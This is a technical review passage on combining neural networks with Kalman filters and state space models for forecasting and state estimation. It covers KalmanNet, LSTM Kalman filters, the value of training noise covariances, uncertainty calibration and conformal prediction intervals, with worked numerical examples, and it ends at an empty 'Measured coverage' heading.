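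| Model | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA with covariates | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| DeepAR | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| Li, Yan and colleagues' model | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |

The improvement over DeepAR is about 3% on both datasets, or two to three of the reported standard deviations. But it covers only four test weeks, and the choice of week can change scores on the electricity data far more than this. The comparison also doesn't include a version of the model without the random state. The GRU receives past observations and passes its output to the decoder, and this recurrent path can leave the random state unused, so the small gain could have come from elsewhere in the design.

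Li, Yan and colleagues present their model as more robust to noise than DeepAR because it does not take past target values directly as inputs. In their equations, however, the GRU receives the previous observation, or a sampled one during forecasting. Errors can therefore compound through the same feedback loop as in DeepAR.

The "interpretable" in the title refers to the covariates, not to the state. A small network gives each covariate a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and multiplies the covariate by it before passing it to the rest of the model. This is a version of automatic relevance determination, a method for shrinking the influence of useless inputs. The weighting was switched off in the comparison with DeepAR. In separate tests on electricity prices, electricity load and Beijing air pollution, the researchers added three series of pure noise to the covariates, and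 all three received low weights. For pollution, the hour, the month and the wind ranked high, which is plausible. In most cases, the model also forecast better with the weights than without them.

The weights seem helpful for screening out useless inputs, but they don't measure each covariate's effect on the forecast. If the network halves a covariate's weight and the next layer doubles its coefficient for that covariate, the forecast stays the same. The load data included temperatures from 25 weather stations, and a high weight on station 6 may be weak evidence of that station's importance if its neighbours record nearly the same temperatures. Letting the covariates influence the transition as well tended to make forecasts worse, possibly because of overfitting. Jung and colleagues found something similar when they removed constraints on DeepState's transition.

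### When the next state has two likely values

All the transitions so far are normal distributions, which have one peak. *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (Ruder and Wojnowicz, 2026) replaces these with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided here by the previous state. The resulting distribution can have any shape, including one with several peaks. The encoder, decoder and transition still train together on an ELBO, and the starting distribution is the learned one from *Latent Matters*.

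Their test is a simulated series in which the state jumps up or down by 4 at every step:

$$z_t = 0.9\, z_{t-1} \pm 4, \qquad y_t = z_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, 0.2)$$

From a state of 10, the next state is 5 or 13 with equal probability. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4, so its peak is at a value that never occurs. Ruder and Wojnowicz trained their diffusion model and a Deep Kalman Filter on 1,024 sequences of 32 steps, with a one-dimensional state and the same tuning procedure for both. They then compared each model's distribution for the last observation with the true one on another 1,024 sequences. The diffusion model reproduced both peaks and came much closer to the true distribution, while the Deep Kalman Filter placed much of its probability between them. The Deep Kalman Filter also reconstructed the observed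 values poorly, which Ruder and Wojnowicz attribute to the normal transition's effect on the encoder.

The simulation was designed to expose the weakness of a normal transition, so the result confirms the mechanism but not its importance for real series. A forecast of 9 already minimizes expected squared error, so the gain is entirely in the shape of the distribution. The test included no recurrent forecaster, although an LSTM that outputs a mixture of two normal distributions could also represent two peaks with far less computation. The diffusion transition has 128 noise-removal steps, so without a faster sampling method, 200 sample paths over ten days would take 256,000 passes through the network, compared with 2,000 for DeepAR.

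## Neural networks inside the Kalman update

The hybrids described so far forecast a series. Engineers often use a Kalman filter for a different task, filtering, which means estimating the current state, such as an aircraft's position or a robot's speed, from noisy measurements. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) separates hybrids that train the whole filter to minimise its estimation error from hybrids that use a network to build a state space model and then filter with it. KalmanNet and the LSTM Kalman filter are of the first kind, and DeepState is of the second.

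A forecaster is trained on the next observation, which is recorded anyway, but these filters are trained on the true state, which someone has to supply for the training period with GPS, motion-capture cameras or a simulator. Nobody can supply the true values of the milk shop's underlying demand.

Filtering also tolerates errors in the transition better than forecasting does, because an estimator gets a new measurement at every step and can correct a bad prediction at once. A ten-day forecast gets no corrections and depends entirely on the transition, so accurate state estimates are weak evidence of accurate forecasts. However, training on the true state gives every entry of the state a fixed meaning and unit.

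### KalmanNet: a learned gain

Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021), in *KalmanNet*, assume that an engineer knows the transition function $f$ and the observation function $h$, at least roughly, but not the noise variances Q and R. The extended Kalman filter needs Q and R only to compute the gain. KalmanNet therefore hands that one computation to a gated recurrent unit and keeps the other steps:

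$$\hat z_{t|t-1} = f(\hat z_{t-1|t-1}), \qquad \hat z_{t|t} = \hat z_{t|t-1} + K_t \left( y_t - h(\hat z_{t|t-1}) \right)$$

The network's inputs are all differences, including the current forecast error, the change since the last observation, the size of the last correction and the last change in the estimate. Taking differences removes most of the predictable movement, so the inputs mainly reflect the noise. The network outputs the gain matrix $K_t$.

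Q, R and the error variance P disappear. The network's hidden vector has to carry any information from them that the update requires, and recovering an error variance from the learned gain requires a separate method. Revach and colleagues also tested a version with three smaller recurrent units, connected in the order the filter would compute Q, the variance of the state and the variance of the forecast. In one experiment this cut the parameters from about 500,000 to 25,000. The connections suggest which variance each unit represents, but training doesn't force the unit to hold it.

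Training minimises the squared error of the state estimate, so nobody has to know the right gain. For a single level, with forecast error $e_t$ and true level $z_t$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial K_t} \left( z_t - \hat z_{t|t} \right)^2 = 2 \left( K_t e_t - (z_t - \hat z_{t|t-1}) \right) e_t$$

Suppose the milk shop could learn its true demand. The prediction was 10 crates, sales were 14 and the gain was 0.5, so the updated estimate was 12. If true demand was 13, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the gain is 2 × (12 − 13) × 4 = −8, and training raises the gain for days like this one. If true demand was 11, the gradient is +8, and training lowers the gain. KalmanNet's gain depends on recent data, so it can change in response to an unusual run of errors.

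In a linear system with known noise, where the Kalman filter is optimal, KalmanNet nearly matched it. Revach and colleagues trained KalmanNet on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on sequences of 200. Its mean squared error was 0.00646, compared with 0.00644 for the Kalman filter. A recurrent network that mapped observations directly to states did tolerably at 20 steps, but its error exceeded 600,000 at 200. Another network reached 0.00649 without computing a gain. It used the known transition to predict the state, took the same differences as KalmanNet for its inputs, and output the correction directly. The known transition and the choice of inputs seem to account for most of the stability over long sequences, while the gain structure mainly made training faster.

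KalmanNet helped more when the model was slightly wrong. In one test the state followed the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, and Revach and colleagues rotated the observations by one degree without adjusting the filters' models to match. At the lowest noise level tested, the extended Kalman filter's squared error was about 35 times KalmanNet's. On real data from a Segway robot, using only noisy speed readings, KalmanNet's squared error was about half the Kalman filter's. The Segway result is weak evidence because the test covered a single stretch of 277 seconds.

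KalmanNet can't be applied directly to other tasks. It never estimates $Q$ or $R$, which the formula for a forecast's variance requires. It could still produce point forecasts by applying $f$ repeatedly, but their accuracy would be limited by the accuracy of the $f$ that the engineer supplied.

### The LSTM Kalman filter: learned transition and noise

In nearly the opposite approach, the LSTM Kalman filter learns the quantities that go into the gain and leaves the gain formula unchanged. Coskun, Achilles and colleagues (2017), in *Long Short-Term Memory Kalman Filters*, designed it to smooth estimates of a person's joint positions in video. A separate network makes these estimates for each frame without using earlier frames, and they jitter. Since each measurement is a noisy copy of the state, the observation matrix is the identity.

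Three LSTMs supply the rest. One predicts the next state from the previous state estimate, a second takes that prediction and outputs the process noise covariance $Q_t$, and a third takes the new measurement and outputs the observation noise covariance $R_t$. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, and an exponential keeps their diagonal entries positive. The filter then propagates $P$ using the Jacobian of the learned transition, adds $Q_t$, and computes the gain and updates the state and $P$ with the standard equations. But the transition LSTM has its own memory, so the state estimate no longer carries all the information about the past.

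Coskun and colleagues first trained their model on the squared error of the updated estimate alone, and the transition LSTM learned nothing useful. The gain was high early in training, so the filter relied almost entirely on the measurements. With a gain of 0.95, only a twentieth of any change in the prediction reaches the final estimate, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. They fixed this by adding a second term to the loss, 0.8 times the squared error of the prediction before the update.

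The LSTM Kalman filter was tested on Human3.6M, a collection of indoor motion-capture recordings. Averaged over eight activities, the error was 75.4 mm for the frame-by-frame network, 75.1 mm after a Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity, 69.9 mm after an ordinary LSTM and 68.0 mm after the LSTM Kalman filter. Most of the improvement came from using an LSTM, and the Kalman structure reduced the error by about 2 mm more. The constant-velocity filter may have helped so little because a frame-by-frame network tends to repeat its mistakes in neighbouring frames, and averaging doesn't remove repeated mistakes.

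Training on squared error doesn't determine the scale of $Q_t$ and $R_t$, because multiplying all the variances by the same factor leaves the estimates unchanged, as in the milk shop example. $Q_t$ and $R_t$ therefore need not equal the actual noise variances, and $P$ need not match the actual size of the errors.

### A 2026 version for unknown dynamics

KalmanNet requires a transition function. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Park et al., 2026) removes that requirement by learning both the prediction and the gain. Its main design uses the idea from Koopman operator theory that a nonlinear system can become linear when its state is given extra entries.

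For example, suppose a state has two entries. At each step, $a$ shrinks to $0.9a$, and $b$ becomes $0.5b + a^2$. The rule for $b$ is nonlinear. Now add a third entry, $c = a^2$. It shrinks to $0.81c$ at each step, and $b$ becomes $0.5b + c$, so a single fixed matrix moves all three entries exactly. Most real systems have no short list of extra entries that works exactly, so Oh and colleagues train a network to find an approximate one. Their extended state $\phi(z)$ is twice as long as the original. The prediction is

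$$\hat z_{t|t-1} = M \phi(\hat z_{t-1|t-1}) + \Delta F_t\, \hat z_{t-1|t-1}$$

The first stage of training fits $\phi$ and the fixed matrix $M$ to pairs of successive true states, then freezes them. The second stage trains two recurrent networks on the error of the final state estimate. One supplies the correction $\Delta F_t$, which changes at every step, and the other supplies the gain, as in KalmanNet.

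The network that produces $\Delta F_t$ takes the current observation, $y_t$, as one of its inputs, so the "prediction" at time t already uses the measurement that the update is about to process. This is harmless for estimating the present, but the equation can't forecast the next step as it stands, whereas a Kalman filter's prediction is always a forecast.

Oh and colleagues tested the design on real drone flights, in which radio beacons gave noisy distance differences. The typical position error was 11.1 cm, against 11.7 cm without the Koopman part. KalmanNet with a transition matrix from linear regression reached 13.2 cm, and an extended Kalman filter with the same matrix reached 14.7 cm. There were only three test flights of 100 readings each. The extended filter was also at a disadvantage unrelated to its structure, because its observation noise came from measured residuals and its process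 noise from hand-tuning on a few validation flights, while gradient descent trained the networks on the error being scored.

### Training the linear filter as well

Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, encountered this handicap in their own work. They wanted to track manoeuvring aircraft with a Doppler radar, which measures a target's distance, its direction and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. The state has six entries, for position and velocity in three dimensions. Their Kalman filter assumed constant velocity, although the simulated targets turned and accelerated. Their neural version, with separate LSTMs for the prediction and update steps, was significantly more accurate.

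The two filters differed in structure, but also in how Greenberg and colleagues had set their parameters. They had trained the LSTMs to minimise the squared error in position. For the Kalman filter they had followed the standard practice of noise estimation. With the true states available, this is a direct calculation:

$$\hat Q = \mathrm{Cov}(z_{t+1} - A z_t), \qquad \hat R = \mathrm{Cov}(y_t - C z_t)$$

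They then kept the linear filter and trained its Q and R by gradient descent on the same squared error as the LSTMs. This optimised Kalman filter beat the LSTM version, both on targets with free motion and on targets that changed speed without turning. They conclude that the LSTM's advantage had come entirely from training. An earlier version, *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021), called the optimised filter only "competitive" with the LSTM, which would still make the network unnecessary for this problem.

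Gradient descent on a covariance matrix needs some care. Take two noise terms with variance 1 and covariance 0.9. If a gradient step raises the covariance to 1.1, the variance of their difference becomes 1 + 1 − 2.2 = −0.2, which is impossible. The Cholesky parameterisation avoids this by writing the matrix as a product:

$$Q = L L^\top, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} e^{\theta_1} & 0 \\ \theta_2 & e^{\theta_3} \end{pmatrix}$$

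Any real values of θ give a valid covariance matrix, so the optimiser can change θ freely. For example, if θ = (0.69, 1, 0), L has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and Q has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). For the radar, Q needs 21 parameters and R needs 10, so the filter that beat the LSTMs has 31 trained parameters.

A common shortcut is to allow only diagonal matrices, which treats the noise terms as uncorrelated. The table gives the mean squared error in five simulated radar scenarios, each with 1,500 training targets and 1,000 test targets.

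| Scenario | Noise estimation | Trained, diagonal only | Trained, full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 151.7 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Constant speed, near the radar | 25.0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Constant speed, spread out | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| Speed changes, no turns | 107.5 | 106.1 | 101.6 |
| Free motion | 125.9 | 121.1 | 118.8 |

Training helped little when targets flew straight at a constant speed, except in the toy problem. In the last two scenarios, where the LSTM had seemed worthwhile, training reduced the error by about 6%. Greenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other variants of the filter, and training gave a lower error than noise estimation in all 20 cases. The error from noise estimation was about 20% higher on average, but much of that gap comes from the toy problem, and without it the average is about 9%. On real video of pedestrians, training reduced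 the squared error by 18%.

### Why the true noise is not the best setting

These results are compatible with the theorem that the Kalman filter minimises squared error when Q and R equal the true noise covariances, because the theorem assumes linear rules and noise that is independent from one step to the next. If either assumption fails, Q and R also have to compensate for the error in the model.

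The toy radar problem breaks only one of the Kalman filter's assumptions. Targets fly at constant velocity, there is no process noise, and noise estimation recovers the sensor noise accurately. But the radar measures only velocity towards or away from it, so the filter needs the target's direction, which it can only estimate. If a target crosses the beam at a speed of 200 and the assumed direction is off by 0.05 radians, the expected Doppler reading is off by about 10, twice the sensor's standard deviation of 5. The effective Doppler noise is therefore much larger than the sensor noise, and it grows with the target's speed. Training raised the filter's Doppler noise parameter about 13-fold relative to its position noise, and the squared error fell from 152 to 84.

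In a second toy problem, the best R is smaller than the true noise. A sensor measures a target's position in a plane, with errors only along the line from the sensor to the target and variance $r_0$ along that line. Noise estimation finds the variance along each axis averaged over all directions, which is $r_0/2$. Suppose $r_0 = 2$ and the predicted position has variance 1 along each axis. The ideal gain is 1/3 along the line and 1 across it, where the measurement is perfect. A filter limited to one gain does best with their average, 2/3, which corresponds to R = 0.5. Noise estimation gives R = 1 and a gain of 1/2. Computing the gain from the average noise differs from averaging the gains, so no simple rule such as "always inflate R" would fix the problem.

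Knowing the noise more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Greenberg and colleagues gave one version of the filter the exact observation noise. In the free-motion scenario, its error was 139.3, compared with 145.6 using estimated noise and 117.9 after training, and more data made noise estimation worse. Revach and colleagues had seen the same effect on the Lorenz attractor, where the extended Kalman filter became unstable even with the correct equations and noise. They had to search for a different Q to stabilise it.

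The 2021 version lists as a limitation that the trained Q and R lose their independent physical meaning as noise. An engineer can't check the trained Doppler noise against the sensor's data sheet, because the trained value also includes the error in direction. Training on squared error also leaves the overall scale of Q and R undetermined, as in the LSTM Kalman filter. So even a linear filter with 31 parameters can lose some interpretability from its training objective alone.

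Greenberg and colleagues argue that a comparison can't show the value of a network if only the network was trained on the score, though they "do not argue against the non-linear models". They name ten studies with this flaw, including KalmanNet and the LSTM Kalman filter. That is a little harsh on these two, because Coskun and colleagues chose the noise settings of their Kalman filters by grid search, and Revach and colleagues usually did so when the model was wrong. But a grid search can cover only a few parameters, and the radar results suggest that the off-diagonal entries of the noise matrices matter when targets manoeuvre. Training the Kalman filter on the score also requires true states, as training the neural filters does.

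### Networks against filters that know the equations

In *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) asked how closely a network with no filter structure can match a classical filter. They simulated five nonlinear systems and trained six kinds of network, each with about 100,000 parameters, to estimate the true state from past observations. For each system, training used 20,000 sequences of 100 steps, and most tests ran for 500 steps. The classical filters needed no training because Liu and colleagues gave them the equations and noise variances of each simulation.

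They tested the extended Kalman filter, a particle filter, the unscented Kalman filter and the ensemble Kalman filter. The unscented filter passes a few chosen points through the equations instead of using a tangent, and the ensemble filter estimates the variance from 50 simulated states. The table shows the median RMSE for three of the systems. Lorenz 96 is a chaotic system often used to test weather methods. In bearings-only tracking, a fixed sensor measures the direction of a moving target but not its distance. The quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

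| Method | Lorenz 96 | Bearings-only tracking | Quadrotor | Quadrotor, outliers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.049 | 308.6 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 0.048 | 180.9 | 8.04 | 8.04 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 0.054 | diverged | 9.96 | 9.96 |
| Particle filter | 0.065 | 362.6 | 128.0 | 114.5 |
| LSTM | 0.119 | 187.9 | 11.4 | 35.1 |
| Mamba | 0.052 | 168.1 | 7.40 | 32.3 |
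| Mamba-2 | 0.052 | 177.8 | 5.70 | 30.7 |

On Lorenz 96, the two Mamba networks came within about 10% of the best classical filter's error without knowing the equations, while the LSTM's error was more than twice as large. Liu and colleagues suggest that Mamba is easier to train for this task because its nearly linear recurrence resembles a filter's update, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

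Mamba had the lowest RMSE in bearings-only tracking, but the unscented filter had a lower mean absolute error (73.4, against Mamba's 82.4). Mamba evidently avoided some very large errors and was slightly worse the rest of the time. Doubling a target's position and velocity leaves every bearing unchanged, so the measurements contain almost no information about distance. Mamba's training data probably helped here, because a network can learn the typical distance from 20,000 examples, while a classical filter depends on its starting assumptions.

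Good equations can greatly reduce error. On the quadrotor, the extended Kalman filter's error was about a twentieth of Mamba-2's. Mamba-2 had a lower error than the unscented filter (5.70 versus 8.04) in the main scores, which exclude sequences with extreme errors. Including those sequences, about 0.2% of Mamba-2's total, raises its error to 30.7, while the unscented filter's stays at 8.04. The exclusion can also make classical filters look better. On a simulated pendulum with several links, it removed 27% of the particle filter's sequences and cut its error from 4.68 to 0.086.

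The classical filters and the networks had different information. The filters used the exact equations, which an engineer rarely has, and Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when those equations are wrong. The networks were trained on two million time steps labelled with the true state. With a twentieth of that data, Mamba-2's median error across the five systems, scaled to each system, rose from 0.175 to 0.292. Training also minimised the networks' squared error, while the classical filters ran with the true noise variances and fixed settings, which gave the networks the advantage that Greenberg and colleagues describe. Training Q and R on the same sequences might have improved the classical filters' scores, especially for the unscented filter on the quadrotor.

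Liu and colleagues scored only point estimates, ignoring the error variances that the classical filters also produce. They left hybrids such as KalmanNet for later work, so the results don't show whether a network with the approximate equations built in would have closed the gap on the quadrotor.

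## Where forecast intervals come from and how far to trust them

Liu and colleagues scored every filter on its point estimates, and most comparisons of hybrids do the same. Even the quantile losses that Jung and colleagues measured for DeepAR and DeepState don't measure coverage separately. A shopkeeper who aims to order enough milk to cover demand nine days in ten needs to know how often the order will actually be enough. How often it is enough depends on which sources of error the model includes.

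### Three sources of forecast error

The Kalman filter's forecast for tomorrow's milk sales has a variance of 4. Observation noise contributes 2, and uncertainty about the state (the error in today's estimate plus overnight process noise) contributes the other 2. This variance leaves out possible errors in Q, R and the transition, which were estimated from a limited record.

Errors in the parameters can matter most at long horizons. Suppose the shopkeeper adds a constant daily growth in demand to the model and estimates the growth rate from 100 days of sales. With Q = 1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 crates a day. The error accumulates daily, so it adds about $(0.1k)^2$ to the forecast variance k days ahead. At ten days it adds 1 to the variance of 13 from other sources, and at thirty days it adds 9 to 33.

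A Kalman filter accounts for the first two sources of uncertainty exactly if its model is right, but it treats the parameters as known. A modeller can move some parameters into the state, as the local linear trend model does with the slope, and the filter then accounts for their uncertainty too. This doesn't work for the noise covariances Q and R, because the model would no longer be linear and Gaussian.

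A variational state model also covers the first two sources, but only approximately. Its decoder supplies the observation noise, its transition supplies the process noise, and its encoder gives a distribution for the current state. Many encoders output a separate standard deviation for each entry of the state and ignore correlations between them. In the Tuesday example from Vuong's hybrid, the level had variance 2, the Tuesday effect had variance 1, and R was 1. After the update, the exact variances are 1 and 0.75, with a correlation of −0.58, because sales measure only the sum of the two. Among encoders that ignore correlations, the one with the best ELBO gives variances of 0.67 and 0.5. Its forecast for Wednesday, which uses only the level, is therefore too narrow, and its variance for the sum of the level and the Tuesday effect is too large, at 1.17 instead of 0.75. Such a model also usually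 learns a single value for each network weight, so it leaves out the third source.

An LSTM that outputs a distribution, such as DeepAR, represents all forecast uncertainty with a single standard deviation. Training fits the standard deviation to errors on past data, so it can cover both observation noise and uncertainty about the state, but it doesn't separate them. It tends to be too small if the network fits its training data more closely than new data, and it may not grow when inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

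### A wrong interval from correct equations

Suppose the shop's filter still assumes Q = 1 and R = 2, but roadworks have made demand less stable and the true Q is now 4. The filter's gain stays at 0.5 and its stated forecast variance stays at 4. To find the real variance, we need an update formula that holds for any gain, not just the optimal one. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, use such a formula, known as Joseph's formula. For a single level it is

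$$P_{t|t} = (1-K)^2 P_{t|t-1} + K^2 R$$

With K = 0.5 and the true Q, the variance P of the estimate converges to the solution of P = 0.25 (P + 4) + 0.25 × 2, which is P = 2. The real forecast variance is then 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, twice the stated value.

An explicit forecast variance is exact only if the model is exact. Here the 95% interval extends 3.9 crates either side of the forecast, but the real standard deviation is 2.83, so the interval covers only about 83% of outcomes. Ten days ahead, the model's variance is 13 but the real variance is 2 + 40 + 2 = 44, and coverage drops to about 71%.

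The point forecasts are only slightly worse. A filter with the correct Q would have a gain of 0.73 and a forecast variance of 7.46, so its typical error would be 2.73 crates instead of 2.83. Someone comparing squared errors could easily miss a fault that more than triples the share of outcomes outside the interval.

The fault does show up in the forecast errors. Their mean square is 8 instead of 4, and consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.25. A correct filter's errors are uncorrelated. If R had been too small instead, the correlation would have been negative, so its sign helps identify the fault. Hybrids need the same check. Shlezinger and colleagues note that adding a network to the transition changes the statistics of the remaining process noise, so the modeller has to estimate Q again. They cite a case where doing so made the filter's calculated variances much more accurate.

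### Recovering a variance from KalmanNet

KalmanNet learns its gain and never computes P. Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models*, showed how to work backwards from the gain. For a single level that is measured directly, the usual equations give

$$K = \frac{P_{t|t-1}}{P_{t|t-1} + R}, \qquad P_{t|t} = (1-K)\,P_{t|t-1} = K R$$

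In the original milk example, we can recover the variance of 1 from the gain of 0.5 and R = 2. The matrix version requires at least as many independent measurements as there are state entries. It also requires R, which KalmanNet doesn't need for estimating the state. If the supplied R is twice the true value, every recovered variance doubles.

Klein and colleagues simulated a single state that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, with Q and R both equal to 1. The variance recovered from KalmanNet matched that of a Kalman filter given the correct model. When they then gave both filters a wrong factor of 0.5, the Kalman filter understated its error, while the variance recovered from KalmanNet stayed close to the actual error.

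This case can be checked by hand. With the wrong factor, the Kalman filter settles to a gain of 0.53 and a stated variance of 0.53, but its actual error variance is 0.89. KalmanNet trains its gain on the actual error, and the best constant gain with the wrong factor is about 0.72. The formula converts this gain to a variance of 0.72, close to the actual error variance of 0.71. Training raised the gain to compensate for the wrong factor, and the formula gives a larger variance for a larger gain. The agreement is approximate because the formula assumes a gain that is optimal at each step under a correct model.

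For the chaotic Lorenz attractor, the mismatch came from sampling a continuous system at discrete times. The extended Kalman filter overestimated its own error, while KalmanNet had a lower error and estimated it fairly accurately.

### Bayesian KalmanNet and its successors

*Bayesian KalmanNet* (Dahan, Revach and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to know R by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Most networks use dropout only in training, but Bayesian KalmanNet keeps it on afterward and runs 20 randomly thinned copies at every step. The mean of the 20 estimates is the state estimate, and their spread is its variance. Dahan and colleagues argue that this spread covers both noise in the system (aleatoric uncertainty) and limited knowledge of the system (epistemic uncertainty).

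The 20 copies can give similar wrong answers, so the spread between them may not match their error. The training loss therefore includes a term that compares the spread with the squared error, and training also adjusts the dropout rates. Computing the squared error requires recordings of the true state, which KalmanNet also needs.

To test the variances, Dahan and colleagues divide each squared error by its stated variance and average the results, scaled so that the target is 1 and higher values mean overconfidence. In a pendulum test, the measurement noise had 100 times the variance that the extended Kalman filter assumed. The logarithm of the score, with a target of 0, was 4.12 for that filter, 0.22 for a black-box recurrent network that outputs its own variance, and −0.08 for Bayesian KalmanNet, which also had the lowest state error. However, a hundredfold error in R is a harsh test for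 the Kalman filter. In a linear test with the wrong Q, the variance recovered from the ordinary KalmanNet was more accurate than Bayesian KalmanNet's. Running the 20 copies one after another also took about 105 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for KalmanNet.

Mortada and colleagues instead train a second recurrent network to supply the noise terms in Joseph's formula. They simulated an object moving at nearly constant speed, with a sensor that switches between two noise levels. On a similar score with a target of 2, their filter scored 1.9 to 2.2 across five settings, while an earlier extension of KalmanNet ranged from 3.2 to 27. But a plain Kalman filter that used only the average noise variance scored 2.0 in every setting. The network's advantage over the plain filter was in accuracy, with a squared error about 20% lower in four of the five settings.

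### Good forecasts with wrong state variances

*Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (Lee, Ahmed and Russell, 2026) objects to training and scoring hybrid filters on point error alone, because this ignores the variances a user needs to judge the filter's reliability. The paper's filter keeps the standard Kalman equations. A small network uses statistics of recent forecast errors to adjust the transition and Q at each step, while R is learned in training and then held constant. Training maximises the likelihood of the measurements, so it doesn't require the true states.

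They tested two versions on recorded drone flights, with 10 cm of simulated noise added to the positions. The flexible version adjusts the transition and Q separately, while the structured version derives both from two physical quantities per axis, velocity damping and the strength of random accelerations. The consistency scores in the table are average squared errors relative to the stated variances.

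| Filter | Position error (cm) | Velocity error (cm/s) | Consistency of measurement forecasts (target 3) | Consistency of state estimates (target 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with fitted Q and R | 8.83 | 37.4 | 3.08 | 9.10 |
| Flexible hybrid | 8.43 | 35.2 | 3.12 | 15.55 |
| Structured hybrid | 8.30 | 33.8 | 3.08 | 6.60 |
| Recurrent network trained on true states | 8.68 | 34.7 | none | none |

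A ranking by point error would put the flexible hybrid ahead of the Kalman filter, although the hybrid's state variances are much worse. The measurement likelihood doesn't reveal the problem either, since the two hybrids are almost equal on it (8.82 and 8.81 per step, lower is better). Nearly all the excess score comes from velocity, which the filter never measures. The velocity score is 12.2 against a target of 3, so the stated standard deviations are about half what they should be. If the errors were normal, a 95% interval for velocity would cover about two thirds of the true values.

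All three filters give well-calibrated forecasts of the next measurement on average. The difference between them matters to someone who uses the state estimates. The evidence is limited to three drones, with two test flights each. In a separate simulation, the state variances of all three filters were too large.

### Ensembles and Bayesian weights

For an LSTM, one option is an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights or on different resamples of the data. Disagreement between the networks estimates the uncertainty about the parameters. It has to be added to the noise that each network predicts:

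$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the members' variances} + \text{variance of the members' means}$$

Suppose five LSTMs forecast 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13 crates, each with variance 4. The variance of the means is 0.5, so the total variance is 4.5. Using only the variance of the means would give a 95% interval of 12 ± 1.4 crates, which would cover only about half of the outcomes if sales vary around 12 with variance 4. Some published intervals have this flaw. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) tested dropout on deep forecasters that output only a point forecast, and coverage was far from the intended 90%.

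Another option is to use Bayesian weights, as Vuong's LSTM hybrid does, or to approximate them with dropout, which takes less computation. The resulting intervals are right if the assumed noise, the prior distribution of the weights and the approximation are all right. A Kalman filter has to meet the same kind of condition. Ensembles have no coverage guarantee. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) argues that these methods also require either substantial changes to the model or a lot of extra computation.

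Training the network on quantile loss doesn't guarantee coverage either. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* reports tests in which 90% intervals from quantile regression covered less than 80% of the outcomes on weather data. On solar data, one model's intervals covered 88.5% of outcomes overall but only 72% at its worst forecast step.

### Conformal prediction

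Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster trains the LSTM on an early period and then records its absolute errors over a later calibration period. With $n$ errors, the half-width of a 90% interval is the $k$th smallest error, where $k$ is $0.9\,(n+1)$ rounded up. For 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest.

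If tomorrow's error is exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This holds regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model.

The method also works on the shop's faulty filter if the calibration period falls after the roadworks began. The errors then have a variance of 8, and the half-width of the 90% interval is about 4.7 crates instead of the stated 3.3. Coverage returns to about 90% even though nobody has found out that Q is wrong. But if all the calibration errors date from before the roadworks, the half-width stays at about 3.3, and the interval covers only about three quarters of the outcomes.

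The second case shows why time series are difficult for conformal prediction. Jin, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, explain that forecast errors depend on one another and change over time, so they are generally not exchangeable. The exact guarantee then no longer applies, and several modified methods offer weaker ones:

- Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the target after every outcome. With a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so the two balance at one miss in ten. This controls the long-run share of misses even if the process changes, but it says nothing about any particular day.
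- EnbPI combines an ensemble trained on resampled data with a moving window of recent errors. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, note that its intervals are valid if the dependence between errors fades quickly enough, but that it adjusts slowly to abrupt changes.
- Jin and colleagues' own method looks up past situations similar to the present one, builds an interval from the errors made then, and rescales it using a calibration period. Its coverage is close to the target if the rescaled errors have a stable distribution.

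Even the exact guarantee holds only on average over days. If one day in ten is a public holiday, intervals that cover 94% of ordinary days and 54% of holidays meet a 90% target. A forecaster can reduce this unevenness by calibrating the error divided by the model's predicted standard deviation, which makes the interval wider on days when the model predicts more noise.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also distinguishes marginal coverage, which treats each forecast separately, from joint coverage of a whole path. If misses were independent, all seven outcomes in a week would fall inside their daily 90% intervals only 48% of the time. A shopkeeper who wants an interval for the weekly total could calibrate on errors in past forecasts of that total, but a 90% interval needs at least nine errors, which take nine weeks to collect if the weeks don't overlap.

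### Measured coverage

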